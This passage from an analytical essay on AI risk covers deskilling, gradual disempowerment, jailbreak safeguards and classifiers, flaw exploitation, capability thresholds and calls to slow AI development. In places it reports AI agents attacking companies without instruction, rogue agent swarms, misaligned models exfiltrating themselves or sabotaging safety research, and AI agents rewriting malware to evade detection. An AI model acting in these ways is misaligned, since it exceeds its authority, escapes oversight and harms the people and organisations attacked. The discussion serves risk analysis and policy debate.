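A later trial is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The first and last figures don't differ significantly, so there was no sign of lost skill and no clear sign of learning. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a smaller loss, or one that takes years.

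The evidence about learners is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems, and 191 of them could ask an AI for help, or get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three extra problems. Those who had used the AI did worse on these and gave up more easily. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors. According to *Brainrot* (2026), this study had 52 participants and the AI didn't make them significantly faster.

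People may also check an AI's work less carefully without losing any skill. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

So beginners who let an AI do the work learn less, while the evidence that experts forget what they know is weak. The effect on beginners may be enough to cause a shortage of people who can supervise AI agents. A company that hires no juniors can rely on its experienced staff to do this for perhaps 20 years, until they retire. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for a job as soon as they think AI will take it, so the shortage could come before AI is good enough to make up for it.

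### Could people simply stop it?

The experiments with agents differ greatly from a real economy. A real clinic that kept missing urgent patients would change its booking system. In the simulated clinic, a few extra instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent achieved without them. Paliskara and colleagues reply that nobody may be able to give such instructions when agents from many companies meet on the open internet. That seems right, but their results still provide no evidence about wages or elections.

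People can also vote. Pensioners have mostly stopped working and don't serve in the army, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Norway has a lot of oil money and remains a healthy democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Both cases are serious problems for the claim that institutions serve only those they need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway depends on people to run everything from the oil rigs to the courts. Both answers are plausible, but neither shows that voting would stop working once people had lost their other kinds of influence.

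Regulation becomes harder as AI becomes more valuable, because a country gives up more by restricting it, and a country that does so alone may fall behind. Governments have sometimes agreed to shared limits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, although its members gave up far less than they would by restricting AI.

Past automation caused real hardship for the workers it displaced, but Bengio and colleagues note that many workers' real wages rose strongly in the longer term. A prediction in 1900 that machines would make most people powerless would have been wrong. The next century could be different because general AI may replace nearly all human skills, while a loom replaces only one, but that argument depends on AI that doesn't fully exist yet. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment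 for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stopped tomorrow, people would probably keep many of their jobs and most of their influence. And if organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will at least have decades to react.

### What would count as evidence?

The thesis is hard to refute as it stands. Kulveit and colleagues say the milder form of disempowerment would look like prosperity, with fast growth and efficient public services, so good economic news would fit their account as well as bad news would. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that small losses of autonomy could add up to wider effects on society "highly speculative", and say that methods for measuring such effects are lacking.

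The argument is easier to test in pieces. It depends on AI reducing the share of the economy that people earn from their work. If AI came to do most office work and that share stayed near 60% in the United States, this would count against the argument. A steep fall would support it, provided the fall was largest in the industries that used the most AI. The early evidence on jobs that Bengio and colleagues cite is too mixed to settle this. After the release of ChatGPT, British firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, while demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

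The argument also depends on governments becoming less responsive to people as they rely on them less. Researchers could choose measures of responsiveness in advance, such as spending on schools, freedom to protest and how often policy follows majority opinion. They could then compare countries where taxes on work shrink quickly with countries where they don't. If the first group hadn't become less responsive after several elections, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, but this would be a poor measure because tax codes were already very hard to understand long before AI.

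Bans on using AI for certain jobs would test the claim that lost influence is hard to win back. If a country allowed only people to sentence criminals or command troops, and kept to this for 20 years although machines would be cheaper, its citizens would have shown that they can still refuse to hand over work to AI. If country after country adopted such a ban and then dropped it to keep up with its neighbours, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

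## Can safeguards and defences keep risk from rising?

In its September report on misuse, Anthropic predicts that the risks of AI models will increase with their abilities "unless AI developers and society's defenders act to make them safer". Few people would dispute so broad a condition, but it is less clear whether the available measures are strong and quick enough to meet it. Developers can block harmful requests and limit who uses their best models, defenders can use the same abilities to repair weaknesses, and companies or governments can demand more protection once an AI passes certain tests.

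### How long safeguards help

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the company's protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. On its more capable models, programs called *classifiers* check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic pays outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round the protections, and fixes those it discovers. Staff vet anyone who needs an exemption. Other controls make it harder to steal the model, since a thief with a copy could remove the other protections. Weaker models have less protection, mainly training to refuse harmful requests.

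In the formula for expected harm, these measures reduce *u*, the share of harmful attempts that get through. They may be one reason Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models. But safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, so a company that thinks it blocks 95% of attempts may be blocking far fewer. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months.

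Safeguards of this kind also protect only the models that a company runs itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the AI safety charity SaferAI gave it. Even if it had refused, users could have trained the refusals out of their own copies.

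The value of safeguards on the best closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. Epoch AI has found an average gap of four months in general ability since January. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking wider, at six to seven months as of October, near the top of the range AISI reported in July.

In the earlier example, safeguards on a new AI blocked 950 of 1,000 would-be attackers, who went back to a weaker AI. This cut expected successes from 10 to 1.45. If a free model then gives those 950 people the same 1% chance of success as the new AI, they add 9.5 expected successes to the 0.5 from the 50 who got through. The total is 10 again, the same as without safeguards.

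By then the developer will probably have a better model with its own safeguards, so attackers stay about half a year behind. But if the best models keep improving, the models attackers can use will improve too. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an attacker six and a half months behind can complete tasks a little under 40% as long as the best models can. The attacker's limit also doubles every 4.7 months, so safeguards delay the increase in risk but don't slow it.

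Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos "moot", because nobody could still restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That is right about the long run, but a short delay still helps if people use it to improve their defences. If a hospital keeps its old software throughout a six-month delay, the delay only postpones the attack.

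### Finding flaws and fixing them

Much of the hope for defence rests on AI finding software flaws before criminals do, and AI is already finding them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.) Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in recorded flaws to searches with AI, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

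| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 in the year | 100,222 by 13 November |
| Exploited flaws as a share of recorded flaws, first half of the year | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws, Google's count | 127 in the year | 141 by the end of August |

A large number of recorded flaws isn't bad news in itself, because the flaws existed before anyone recorded them. The number that attackers exploit matters more. VulnCheck says the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but when the total doubles, a steady share still means twice as many exploited flaws. If the share is the same in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and will exploit about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026.

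The records for the first half of 2026 look better. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws, or 1.4% of the roughly 35,000 recorded. The share for the first half of 2025 was 1.9%, which is about 460 flaws if half of that year's total had been recorded by the end of June. On that assumption, recorded flaws grew by nearly half, while exploited ones grew by only about 8%. VulnCheck (2026) also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

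Exploitation may have increased in the autumn. If the share stayed at 1.4% until mid-November, attackers exploited about 900 of the flaws recorded since June, or about 200 a month, compared with about 80 a month in the first half of the year. If exploitation didn't speed up that much, the 1.4% mostly reflects the earlier months. Attackers sometimes take months to exploit a flaw, so the final share for the autumn isn't known yet.

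Google's narrower count has already risen, from 11 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to about 18 a month (141 in eight months). Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster attacks on serious flaws that software makers had already disclosed and fixed, rather than to a large number of secret ones.

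A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can help them break into any computer that hasn't installed it. Epoch AI tested this with the browser Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its code before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and the victim had to click only once. When an AI can do this in the days before an update goes out, finding and fixing more flaws protects people only if the updates also reach them sooner.

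Many flaws get fixed slowly or not at all. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's AI models to find flaws in other people's software. By July it had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). In November the same magazine reported on VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list. The list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed.

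Some of the flaws still listed as unfixed may be trivial or false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without updating the list. But if only 4% were ever fixed, attackers would have many more flaws to use. In the earlier toy model of a program with 100 flaws, where attacker and defender each find 90% of them, the attacker can use nine flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds, and about 87 if it fixes only 4%. An AI that finds flaws ten times as fast doesn't help much if the maintainer is a volunteer with little time to fix them.

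AI that writes and tests fixes could relieve this shortage, in which case a new capability would reduce expected harm. So far there is little sign that the flaws AI finds are unusually dangerous. By the middle of the year, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck attributed to AI tools. That is 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

Repairing a flaw also has an advantage over detecting an attack, because attackers can't reopen a repaired flaw by rewriting their malware. Security companies used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forced the attackers to rewrite it. The Russian espionage group described earlier had AI agents do the rewriting. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get round new detection faster than defenders can install it. Some of the group's malware also stopped victims' computers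 from receiving security updates, so the new detection never reached them.

### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a fix to a million computers overnight at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and delivered, then injected into one person at a time. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was extraordinarily fast. If a closed model could help someone cause a pandemic and an open-weight model could do the same six months later, the delay would be too short to develop and approve such a vaccine, even if scientists knew from the start which virus to prepare for.

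Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012, later compared harms by how well society can adapt to them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he argues that if AI makes fraud easier, the first cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, perhaps with the same AI, before losses become enormous. People have much less chance to learn from the first case when the harm is a pandemic.

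It therefore makes sense to rely more on restricted access in biology than in cybersecurity, although the restrictions will probably last no longer. The time gained would be best spent on defences that work against many diseases, such as screening orders for genetic material, better ventilation and stocks of masks. The difficulty of laboratory work also gives some protection, as the beginners in Cambridge found, but this protection is accidental, and nobody can strengthen it if AI erodes it.

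### From a test result to a safeguard

Safeguards cost money and annoy honest users, so companies would rather not put the strongest ones on every model. Several have adopted *if-then commitments* instead. The company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will have specific protections in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. The level of ability that triggers the protections is a *capability threshold*, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

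Karnofsky describes roughly the following procedure.

1. The company names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon.
2. It gives its models tests that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is far from the threshold, and the company can carry on.
3. When a model passes the easy tests, they no longer reassure anyone, so the company needs harder ones. The hardest is a *limit eval*, in which the AI might guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon.
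4. If a model does well even on that, the company assumes that it may have the dangerous ability and puts the protections in place.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was close to a limit eval, and it took eight weeks and 153 volunteers. No company could run a trial like that for every model, so most decisions rely on the easier tests.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels. The 2025 version of its framework required safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI said that their success on its hardest simulated network supported the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra is publicly available despite this rating, which describes what a model can do without safeguards and so doesn't measure the danger to the public.

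A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to assess capabilities and safeguards together, across all its models. For each threat it considers both *marginal risk*, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and *absolute risk*, which is the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Absolute risk deals well with the problem, described earlier, of several developers each adding little to a danger that the others would have created anyway. If it would be disastrous for every developer to copy Anthropic's practices, Anthropic's absolute risk is high however badly its competitors behave.

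In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would sabotage important work as "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said it didn't plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos.

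The higher rating fits the idea that risk rises with capability, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Anthropic raised the rating after learning that it had been too confident in its models and security, so some of the risk may already have been there, unnoticed, in February. Words such as "low" also cover a wide range, so the risk could double without changing the rating, or a small increase could change it.

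Outsiders have disputed some of the ratings. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. By August, models were doing so well on Anthropic's best tests of this ability that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

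In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a partly admiring review of the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats. Mowshowitz also notes that the misalignment scenario excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic's February description of the corresponding threat had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The narrower scenario may be easier to analyse, but it leaves out much of the harm that an AI without goals of its own could do.

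### Do dangers come in steps?

A threshold works best when danger rises suddenly, as it can when an AI supplies the one skill an attacker lacks. A company would do well to set its threshold at that point. When danger grows gradually, a threshold can have an odd effect. In the following invented example, 1,000 people try to misuse each model, and the company adds safeguards when the chance of success reaches 5%.

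| Model | Chance of success | Share not blocked | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 1% | 100% | 10 |
| Model just below the threshold | 4.9% | 100% | 49 |
| Model at the threshold | 5% | 5% | 2.5 |

The most capable of the three models is the safest, while the one that narrowly passed as harmless is the most dangerous. In practice, companies also have some safeguards on their weaker models, so the difference in risk would be smaller. The example still suggests setting thresholds low or adding protection in several stages.

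Thresholds also cover only a few fields. Karnofsky proposes six, for chemical and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and automated AI research. To qualify, a threat needs a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. It must also be hard to prevent, because people might as well take easy precautions immediately. Most new abilities fall far short of these limits. People who use thresholds are therefore assuming that a few abilities carry most of the catastrophic risk, and that society can deal with the rest as it arises.

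Critics rightly object that thresholds miss systemic harm. No test of a single model would show that it had learned enough bookkeeping to weaken the ties between governments and taxpayers. More thresholds wouldn't help, because no company would make its model refuse to keep accounts. Societies will have to deal with that kind of harm through taxes, labour laws and voting.

The objection about unforeseen combinations of abilities is harder to answer, because such combinations can lead to the catastrophes that thresholds are meant to prevent. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a disaster, such as copying itself out of the company or weakening safety research. Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable list but doesn't accept that dealing with those eight makes other routes to disaster unlikely. Safeguards that work against all eight may still fail against a route that isn't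 on the list.

Karnofsky's partial answer is that one threshold can serve as an early warning for several dangers. For example, an AI that could do AI research by itself would probably be good at many other things, so a company that strengthened its general protections at that point would be better prepared for dangers nobody had listed. But this works only if the warning comes before the danger, and it may not, because AI has turned out to be much better at some tasks than at others.

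Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic changed its definitions between its two reports, and its threshold for new biological weapons now considers only whether AI can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz expects a company to change its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act cautiously if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it also removes much of the point of a promise, which is to bind a company when the promise is hard to keep.

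### Would slower progress help?

If protection can't keep up with AI capabilities, another option is to slow their development. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the industry might have to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused its model training because of the incident.

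In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he no longer thought investing in protection was enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*).

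That warning is mostly about agents acting without instructions, but the argument for more time applies just as well to misuse. Suppose better AI doubles the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds every six months, while every nine months better safeguards halve the share of attempts that get through. After 18 months, the chance of success is eight times as high and the share that gets through has fallen to a quarter, so expected successes have doubled. If AI improved more slowly and took nine months to double the chance of success, expected successes would stay the same, and if it took 18 months, they would halve over that period.

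This depends on protection improving as fast as before, which it might not. Defenders use AI too, so a slowdown would also delay the models that find and fix flaws, along with new medicines and other benefits. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the opposite side at a conference three days after Amodei's essay, with the advice "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in faster development because it sells chips to AI companies, but a slowdown would still delay these benefits.

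Another drawback of a slowdown by only the leading companies is that open-weight developers could catch up. If the leaders progressed at half speed while open-weight developers continued at full speed, a six-month gap would close in a year, and safeguards on the best closed models would then protect hardly anyone. Some open-weight developers may depend on copying the leaders, in which case they would slow down too and the gap would last longer.

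For this reason, people who favour a slowdown disagree about whether one country can do it alone. In a second essay in late November, Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

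Lifland is mainly worried about superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with people. A shorter delay could help a lot with misuse and accidents, because much of the work is well understood but people haven't done it. The NCSC thought good security practice could have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn. An agreement with China would matter more in biology, where a weapon made with any country's model could threaten every other country.

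Someone would also have to decide what pace of AI development is too fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown, the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in the same order would benefit Anthropic.

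Amodei's proposals partly meet this objection. They include independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines the principles in Amodei's second essay for laws on testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Ball quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators would change that only if they could publish their findings without the company's permission.
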